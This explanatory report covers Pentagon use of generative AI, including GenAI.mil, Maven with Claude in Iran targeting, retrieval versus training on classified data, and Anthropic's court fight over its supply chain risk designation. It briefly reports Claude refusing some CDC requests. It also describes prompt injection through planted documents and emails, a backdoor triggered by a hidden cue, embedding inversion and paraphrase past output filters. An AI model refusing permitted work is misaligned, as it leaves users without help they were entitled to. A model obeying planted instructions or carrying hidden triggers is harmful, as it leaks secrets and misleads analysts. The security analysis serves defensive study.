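The Department's staff have taken up AI quickly. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that about 80,000 were using generative AI when Trump returned to office in January 2025. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December that year with Google's Gemini as its only model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that staff saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and that some had not heard of the platform before.

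The platform had 1.5 million users by June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported Mazol's statement on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. Two days later Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so Mazol was probably repeating the July figure. The 500,000 near-daily users, about one in six of the Department's personnel, are a better measure of demand, since many people will open a new tool once.

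ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August. All three are approved there for sensitive unclassified data and nothing higher. Vincent (2026) writes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT is meant to support planning, policy, logistics and administration, with travel forms as one example. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI's version keeps the Department's data in its own environment and does not use it to train models.

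These figures are strong evidence that people want AI at work but only weak evidence that they need models trained on classified data, since a model can fill in a travel form without being trained on intelligence reports. The figures may matter more later, because Mazol said the Department would bring the leading models to its secret and top secret networks and to its special access programs, which have even tighter rules. If hundreds of thousands of people start to use AI on those networks, they may find that the models don't have enough information about their subjects.

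### Choosing targets in Iran

The war in Iran is better evidence, because the military used a language model with classified data there. The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February. According to CSIS, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Claude as its language model, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reported that Palantir's system also recommends weapons, taking into account stock levels and past performance against similar targets.

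Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not identify the tools. In May, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026) reported more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days, or about 355 a day.

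An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, credited language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS took this estimate from a book by Katrina Manson, the reporter who wrote about Microsoft's model for spies. The estimate covers only speed, and the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and bombs are available and on target lists that planners made before the war. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in Iran.

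Defense One (2026) warned that the push for faster AI could overwhelm planners' ability to check the data. On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor cited media reports that the building had once been used as a military complex.

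That finding doesn't show whether Maven or Claude had proposed the building as a target. But outdated records are a problem for any system that relies on them, and training could make the problem worse, because a model may keep repeating an old entry after an analyst has corrected the database.

The war also shows how much a model can do without training on classified data. Nobody has reported that Claude had any such training, and Maven's software gave it the data it needed. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. A model trained on the military's records might have picked better targets or made fewer mistakes, but no public test has compared models with and without that training.

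Some of Maven's best-known results do not depend on Claude. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the system to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. CSIS dates the exercises behind this comparison to 2023 and 2024, and Palantir did not announce that it would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024. Most of that gain therefore probably came from computer vision and from putting all the data on one screen. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Better software can reduce the time spent gathering data without changing a model's weights.

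### Why government tools lag behind

In September a US official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes at home with a paid version of Claude would take four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate. Another official at the same conference was happier, and uses AI for "anything I can" and refuses to look at staff work that hasn't been through it at least once.

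The unhappy official gave three reasons. GenAI.mil has no API access, so other programs can't send requests to the model, and the official can't build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox. None of these problems is a lack of military knowledge. The model that worked so well at home was also an ordinary commercial one, so training on classified data can't explain why it was better.

The complaint about agents seems to conflict with Harper's report that staff had built 100,000 agents with GenAI.mil by April. The two officials may mean different things by "agent". Anyone can save a set of instructions in a chat window and call it an agent, but one that reads email, opens files and acts on what it finds needs access to other programs, which the official lacked.

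New models have also been slow to arrive. Hegseth said in January that Grok would be on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, by the end of the month, but it did not appear until 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was added to the same platform only after months of security testing. CSIS quotes Michael as saying that on classified networks a company can't install its software the way it would on a public cloud, and that adding a supplier takes a lot of work.

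| Obstacle | Would training on classified data help? |
|---|---|
| The model can't connect to email and other programs | No |
| New models arrive months late | No, it would add another step |
| Data is scattered across separate databases | No, someone has to gather it before training can start |
| There is too little computing power | Perhaps, if a smaller trained model can replace a larger one |
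| The model doesn't know the classified record | Perhaps, but retrieval might help as much |

Most of the lag that officials have described in public therefore comes from software, approvals and access to data. Their complaints are about unclassified work, where a model needs few secrets, so they don't refute the case for training. People on classified networks may have different complaints that they can't share with reporters. Still, an agency that fixed its access problems first would learn how much of the lag remained, and would need the same clean, connected data if it later decided to train.

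The computing shortage is another argument for specialized models. Stanley said in September that the Department doesn't have enough capacity and needs models of the right "size and scope and shape" for each job, to reduce the cost of running them. Per token, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about one-fourteenth as much computing as one that uses a trillion. If training on an agency's own files let the smaller model do one narrow job as well as the larger one, the same chips could handle about 14 times as many requests. Stanley did not mention classified training, however, and a small commercial model may already be good enough for some jobs.

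## The security case against: keep secrets out of the model and let it look them up

Retrieval would also put the military's data to use, as Hegseth ordered, without changing a model's weights. Opponents of training can therefore accept that analysts use AI with secret documents. They want the documents to stay outside the model, where an agency can still decide who reads each one.

### Leaks to the outside and leaks inside the military

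Mehta warned that a shared model could leak secrets within the military. He told O'Donnell that, with the right setup, there is very little risk of the data reaching the public internet or going back to OpenAI. As an example of the harder problem of internal leaks, he described an operative whose name is in the files of the unit that works with them. A model trained on those files could reveal the name to another part of the Department that has no right to it, which could put the operative in danger.

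A leak to the outside has to get past a closed network and the rules that keep the trained copy on approved machines. A spy or disloyal employee could still smuggle something out, but would do better to take the documents than the model. The 10 billion tokens in the earlier training example come to about 40 gigabytes of text, less than a third the size of the trained model, and someone who stole the model would still have to extract the secrets from it.

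No such barriers separate the people who share a model. They are meant to ask it questions, and a leaked name would look like any other answer. Clearances don't solve this, because people with clearances sometimes leak. Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guard member who posted secret documents on the chat service Discord, had a top secret clearance and a job maintaining computer networks. His superiors had warned him about looking at intelligence he didn't need.

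Brian Raymond, the former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets. An analyst working on Iraq could ask for the real names of the agency's sources in some Asian country. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, who now studies defense technology at CSIS, called the problem "kind of a Catch-22", because the agency has to give a model enough information to do its job, but that is also too much for it to hold safely.

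Raymond has a commercial interest. Unstructured converts agencies' files into a form that software can search securely, and he told German that GenAI.mil would "unlock a lot of demand for what we build". An agency that trained a model would also need its files converted, so the company might find customers either way, but his warning still promotes retrieval. Harding works for a think tank, and her remark doesn't favor either method. Retrieval is attractive because it offers a way around her dilemma. The agency gives the model a great deal of information, but only for as long as it takes to answer one question.

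### How an analyst looks something up

The CIA is already building retrieval into its analysts' daily work, according to MeriTalk's *CIA enters scale phase of AI adoption*. German describes how a secure version would work for an Iraq analyst who wants the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf.

The agency has already split its files into passages and indexed them. In a well-designed system, each passage keeps the markings of the file it came from, including which groups may read it. When the analyst logs in, the system looks up her groups, and the database searches only the libraries or passages open to them. If it finds, say, three recent reports on Navy deployments, the system sends them with her question to a commercial model on secure servers. Many such systems erase the session once she has her answer.

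The access check is part of the search itself. Let A(p) be the set of people allowed to see passage p. For a user u, the database searches only

L(u) = { p in the library : u ∈ A(p) }

From these it picks the passages closest to the question q, which we can call R(q, u). The model then produces an answer y with probability

p(y | q, R(q, u); θ)

The weights θ are the same for everyone, so the answer depends on who is asking only through R.

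AWS's *Implement effective data authorization mechanisms to secure your data* illustrates the check with an invented company that keeps a finance file and a human resources file in one library. Each file contains a secret key. Without a filter, a search for "What is the SECRET_KEY?" returns both keys. With a filter for human resources, it returns only that department's. The software sends the filter to the database separately from the question, so a user can't get around it with clever wording. The company could also keep two separate libraries. In another post, AWS notes that filters on a shared library separate the documents only logically, which is weaker than separating the infrastructure.

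A lookup system protects secrets better if it checks the user's permissions before any text leaves the database. Some systems instead search the whole library and then remove the passages the user may not see. By then the forbidden text has left the database and may be in a log or on its way to the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, reports that checking permissions after the search exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of base queries, and that checking inside the database removed the exposure.

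### Why the weights have no such check

After training on the same reports, the model has new weights θ′, and the probability of an answer is

p(y | q; θ′)

The model's output no longer depends on who the user is, and the operative's name carries no label that software could check against a list of groups. An agency can decide who may use the model, but that decision applies to everything the model learned.

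Developers could tell the model who is asking and instruct it to withhold what that person may not see. The model would then decide access itself, and it would sometimes be wrong. *ARBITER* (2025) tested language models as gatekeepers for a retrieval system, using invented roles, and they enforced the access rules with 85% accuracy. If 10,000 analysts each asked ten questions a day, that rate would mean 15,000 wrong decisions daily, some needless refusals and some leaks. The tests used models that a company can run locally, and stronger ones would probably do better. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead steered the model's internal calculations toward the user's permissions. This reduced violations by up to 86.5%, so about one in seven violations remained in the best case.

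A filter on the model's answers can stop it from quoting a classified report but still let it paraphrase the report, which is just as dangerous for an operative. When Liu and colleagues added a filter to a retrieval system to stop it from copying private text, copied runs of 20 tokens fell to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts, because the model could reword them.

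Brandon Stackpole, a program manager in an Army signal command, is a rare public advocate of training models on classified libraries, though not a senior Pentagon official. Even he wants retrieval as a safeguard. In *Building a Specialized GPT*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications, he writes that such a model should first find documents that contain the answer and then cite them, rather than answer from memory. He is concerned about invented facts, and citations do help an analyst catch those. But the secrets would still be in the model's weights, and a user who got the model to break the rule could still reach them.

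Lookup also makes a leak easier to investigate. The database can record which passages it gave to whom, so if the operative's name gets out, investigators can list everyone who received it. A log of a trained model's answers would show who saw the name, but not which report it came from. But the agency has to store the lookup record securely, and a system that erases everything at the end of a session would destroy it.

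### Where lookup fails

The filter depends on accurate document labels, but the Department described high error rates and frequent over-classification in an August notice to industry, Lawrence reports. According to the notice, hundreds of officials make the original classification decisions with outdated programs. If an official marks a report too low, the database will return it to people who shouldn't see it, and if the mark is too high, an analyst who needs the report won't find it. Liu and colleagues found that corrupted labels brought leaks back even when the database checked permissions before returning anything.

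Wrong labels would also compromise a training set, and they would be harder to fix there. Someone can correct a label in a searchable collection in a minute, while a model would need retraining. Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much. That would lower the risk of either method, though the exceptions include the names of operatives.

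Permissions can also be too broad. In September 2025 an Army technology official reviewed the prototype of NGC2, a battlefield network that Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building. Any authorized user could open all of its data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system did not log what they did, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). "We cannot control who sees what," the official wrote in a memo. Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that the company had already dealt with the concerns, while Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer said the memo was part of the process of finding and fixing such problems. NGC2 does more than supply documents to a language model, but a retrieval system on a network like that would have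 had no working permissions to enforce.

Software can also fail to enforce correct labels. Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let its Copilot assistant summarize confidential emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders, despite labels that should have blocked it, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports. The company identified the bug in January 2026 and began releasing a fix in February.

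The index is also a target. Researchers showed in 2023 that software can turn the list of numbers stored for each passage back into most of the original text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that anyone who can read the index can read the documents. Deleting a passage may not remove it immediately. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that recovered text from deleted entries, which stay in some indexes until somebody rebuilds them. The attack barely worked on clinical notes because the recovery software handled medical language badly. Intelligence jargon might give the same protection for a while, but an adversary could train software to handle it.

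A hostile document in the library can mislead the model without breaking any access rule. An attacker writes a passage that the search will rank highly for a certain question, and includes a false answer or an instruction to the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most research on attacks was about planted text of this kind, but few defenses tried to keep it out of the library. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed because they deliberately collect their adversaries' writing. A foreign navy could leave a false sailing order where it expects American spies to find it, and include an instruction to any AI that reads it.

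Planted text can even cause a leak between colleagues. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft describe an employee, Alice, who uses an assistant to answer an email in which Bob has hidden instructions. The assistant fetches documents that Alice may read but Bob may not, then encodes some of their contents in a harmless-looking reply. The attack can succeed even if people review both messages. The system therefore has to check the permissions of everyone who will receive the answer, not just Alice's.

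These faults are serious, but most of them give an agency little reason to prefer training, because planted text can also corrupt a training set and whoever prepares the data has to rely on the same labels. One fault is specific to retrieval. An analyst whose library lacks an important report may get a confident but incomplete answer, with no sign that anything is missing. The system could warn her that it holds restricted reports on the subject, but their existence may also be secret.

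### Permitted facts that add up to a secret

A user can also work out a secret from documents they are allowed to read. A paper from Wharton's Mack Institute gives the example of a satellite photograph of a field, which may not need to be classified. The same photograph combined with the date, time, location and satellite's orbit can be highly classified, presumably because the combination shows what the satellite can see and when.

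The access filter checks one passage at a time, so it can't catch a secret that can be inferred from several permitted documents. Suppose an analyst is allowed to read a fuel order for 13 May, a notice cancelling a crew's leave from the same day and a request to repair a radar by June. Each document passes the check, but together they suggest that the frigate will sail in mid-May without a working radar, which was the secret in the shipyard report.

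People have always been able to piece together scattered clues, but language models do it faster and across more documents. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives an example from public data. A researcher posts a "first paper" acceptance email from a security conference with the personal details blacked out, and in another post mentions good food near campus, which reveals the city. An AI agent can compare these clues with the conference's public list of papers and authors to narrow down who the researcher is, though no single page identifies them.

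The US military calls this problem classification by compilation. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes a model trained only on unclassified, publicly released Army text. Its developers thought the model was very unlikely to produce more highly classified content, but they still named compilation as a risk of all language models and one of "unique concern to the DoD".

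Keeping secrets out of the weights limits, but does not remove, the risk that a model will combine facts into a new secret. With retrieval, the model can combine only facts the user is allowed to read, while a model trained across compartments could combine facts from all of them. An agency could also have a second program check finished answers for dangerous combinations, but that program would have to recognize secrets that nobody has written down yet.

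### A model for one cleared group

Mehta's objection applies to a model that several groups share. If only the unit that works with the operative could use a model trained on its files, anyone who could extract the operative's name would already be allowed to read it.

Bhatt and colleagues turn this into a rule: a user may have a trained model only if that user may read every document in its training set. If A(d) is the set of people allowed to read document d, the permitted users of a model trained on a collection D are

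U(D) = the people who belong to A(d) for every d in D

Under this rule, it doesn't matter how much the model has memorized, because its users already have permission to see anything it could reveal. The rule still depends on correct labels and doesn't address compilation. Microsoft has a commercial interest in it, because it sells a product that uses a version of this approach.

The drawback is that each added document can shrink the group but never enlarge it. For example, an agency might have 1,000 analysts and 100,000 reports. All the analysts are allowed to read 20,000 of the reports, 200 are allowed to read another 30,000 about the Persian Gulf, and 150 are allowed to read the remaining 50,000 about China. Only ten are allowed to read everything.

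| Training set | Reports | Permitted users |
|---|---|---|
| General reports only | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| General and Persian Gulf | 50,000 | 200 |
| General and China | 70,000 | 150 |
| Everything | 100,000 | 10 |

When an administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination with the highest number of documents multiplied by number of users. Here that would mean the model trained on general reports, which is the least useful to a specialist. An agency would do better to choose the group first and then train on everything that every member may read.

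The Pentagon could build one model for the Gulf analysts and another for the China analysts, or use one adapter for each compartment. But real agencies have many more compartments, and analysts belong to different combinations of them. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. *Permit* (2026) notes that maintaining separate modules becomes expensive as roles and permission levels multiply. With retrieval, an analyst who joins a second compartment can search its documents too. With separate models, she would have to question each one in turn and might miss a link between a Gulf report and a China report, even though finding such links was one of the main reasons for training.

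In *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024), Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said the agency often keeps data apart for legal reasons, not for security. So people who are all cleared to read two collections might still not be allowed to merge them.

Permissions also change after training. If an analyst leaves the Gulf team, the agency can end her access to the team's model the same day, just as it would with a library. But if a report moves into a tighter compartment, the agency has to retrain the model without it or remove the users who aren't cleared for that compartment.

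## The dispute over limits on military use, and the break with Anthropic

The Department relies on companies for its AI models, whether it trains them on classified documents or has them look the documents up. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model on the Department's classified networks, but the Department broke with Anthropic in early 2026 because the company would not give up two limits on military use.

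### From approval to ultimatum

Claude reached the classified networks in 2024 through Palantir and Amazon. Good relations followed, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued that ruling in one of two lawsuits over the break. The Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025. One of its agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In July 2025 Anthropic won one of the four agreements worth up to $200 million each.

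Anthropic's terms restricted how the Pentagon could use Claude. By January 2026 they allowed the Pentagon to use it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, and they were looser than the terms for ordinary customers. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target, decide that it meets the conditions for an attack and fire, with no person involved. Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

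The dispute started in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop every limit and accept a term allowing the Department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

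Hegseth's January memo had made such a term compulsory in AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for defense, to obtain Claude without the limits.

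Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company working with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The attack on Iran, in which US forces used Claude, began the next day.

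Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". The Department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The order dates from 6 March according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny, but Lin dates it to 5 March.

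### The Department's reasons

Michael made the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. His main concern was control, and he argued that a military can't plan an operation around a tool if the supplier may object to its use. He later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department at a 4 December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

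He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But a written limit would also affect borderline cases. Suppose a commander approves an attack on a swarm of armed boats and wants software to choose which boat to hit first. Lawyers might disagree about whether that is autonomous warfare or a decision made by a person. Under Anthropic's terms, the company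 would have a say in the answer, possibly in the middle of a battle.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He wrote that "operational uncertainty" arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. He also filed a brief supporting the Department in the appeals court.

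Michael also feared that Anthropic could tamper with the model. He wrote that the Department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might try to disable or alter it during a war. A developer that did this before delivery would be poisoning the model. It could add training examples that teach the model to behave normally except when a certain cue appears, for instance to overlook frigates in any report that names one particular port. If the cue turns up in one prompt in a million, and testers try 10,000 prompts at random, the chance that they hit it even once is

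P = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Checking the files' digital fingerprints wouldn't reveal the cue either. The danger is real, but it exists with every supplier's model, and Lin found no basis in the evidence for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own.

Another problem was that the Department depended on one company, which Michael later called a mistake. If a sole supplier refuses a request, analysts have nothing else to use, and they can't check a suspicious answer against a second model. This is a strong argument for adding suppliers, but it doesn't explain why the Department had to shut Anthropic out, since keeping Claude alongside the new suppliers would also have reduced the dependence.

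### Anthropic's replies

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons largely on technical grounds. He told the Department that Claude could not yet choose and attack targets reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements from commercial brokers, and a model could turn billions of those records into a profile of each person. A term allowing "all lawful uses" would permit anything Congress had not thought to forbid. The term would offer little more protection on weapons, because the Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that its leaders can rewrite.

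Anthropic also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't control, change or shut down a model once the Department is running it. The finished model's weights stay fixed, so new data can't make it "drift," as Michael had feared it might. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving.

This answers the fear of a remote "kill switch" well but the fear of poisoning only partly, because tests can miss a well-hidden cue. The government's lawyers changed their argument accordingly. Lin wrote that they backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and argued instead that it could secretly alter a model in advance. They also conceded that its technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the Department's trust in the company as the only difference between Anthropic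 and its rivals.

Before Trump and Hegseth acted, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the overseas operation. The evidence doesn't show what had worried the executive, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop that use. The December meeting is harder to dismiss, because although Anthropic probably meant its offer of exceptions as a concession, a commander who has to phone a company for permission in an emergency would not see it as one.

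The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. Such refusals come from a model's training, so they can occur even when the contract allows the request. Anthropic would not have eliminated them just by accepting the "all lawful uses" term.

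### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. The laws define the term in similar words, but the differences were decisive.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defense law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
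| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Department, 25 September |

Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, took only weeks to temporarily block the first designation and the orders of 27 February. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She noted that the Department's instructions for the 2010 law, issued two years after Congress passed it, described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company that openly refuses a contract term hardly fits that description, and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the law's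 definition.

She also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael was still negotiating with the company the day after Hegseth signed the designation. By April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity. The Department offered no evidence to explain why it would work on sensitive projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk, though it could reply that it wanted the technology but distrusted the supplier.

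Lin concluded that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government. Michael's memo had counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She wrote that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes, but that the measures against Anthropic went much further. Her ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

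### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic fared worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

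In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Rao. Fifteen outside briefs had supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, while only Thayer's had supported the Department.

Katsas began with the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. He held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

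Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch but did not think this settled the matter, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and the Department can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber". This is the strongest part of the opinion, because a supplier can change the next version even if it can't alter the current one.

The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin had found nothing in the record of the parallel designation showing which alternatives the Department considered. Katsas held that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. He also rejected the complaint about notice, because the Department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March and considered the company's response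 before refusing in June to change the decision.

Katsas and Lin drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and Katsas pointed out that the Department took no action against it until the company refused the contract term. The opinion treats Hegseth's angry post of 27 February as a complaint about the contract, and Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and that the threat of a designation came only after the dispute reached the press.

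Lin also relied on the government's statement in a filing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the Department's contractual rights. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the risk, which makes the refusal less convincing as the whole reason for the designation. The Department could answer that a company that had accepted the term would have less motive to tamper, but motive doesn't matter under Katsas's reading of the law.

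### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law and did not reach the free speech question. Bot Mutiny reports that she interpreted "manipulate" by looking at the words around it. Congress listed it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Henderson concluded that "manipulate" here means something deliberately subversive and deceptive, which does not describe a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

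She also warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept whatever the secretary demanded or face the same designation. The point has some force, because every major developer trains its models to refuse certain requests, and any of these companies could therefore count as a supply chain risk under the majority's definition. The law still requires the secretary to find an exclusion necessary, but the court deferred heavily to Hegseth's judgment on that.

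Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. Such legislative history can help explain a law, but it does not bind a court, and many judges give it little weight when they think the text is clear.

### What the rulings leave in force

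Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law, so both rulings can stand. The Department may keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors and with the rest of the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings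 that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and none was about buying AI for a war.

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its defense-related revenue by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that loss would come from companies that stop using Claude to stay on good terms with the Pentagon, since the canceled agreement was worth at most $200 million. But winning in court would not bring Claude back to the classified networks unless the Department wanted it there.

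### The companies that took over

The Department had begun arranging replacements for Anthropic before it signed the designation. On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks, and xAI also reached an agreement for classified work that month. Amodei wrote to his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". The government later cited this leaked message in court as evidence of Anthropic's hostility, although Lin found no sign that officials knew of the message when Hegseth signed the designation.

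On 1 May the Department announced its agreements with eight companies for IL6 and IL7 networks. They included OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Reflection AI. The list also names SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, instead of Grok's maker, xAI, because SpaceX had bought xAI in February. Reports that still refer to xAI mean the same supplier.

Moving the work took most of the year. The removal order's 180-day deadline passed at the beginning of September. By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved, and Michael expected the rest to follow by October. The Department has since said that it no longer uses any Anthropic products, including in Palantir's Maven system.

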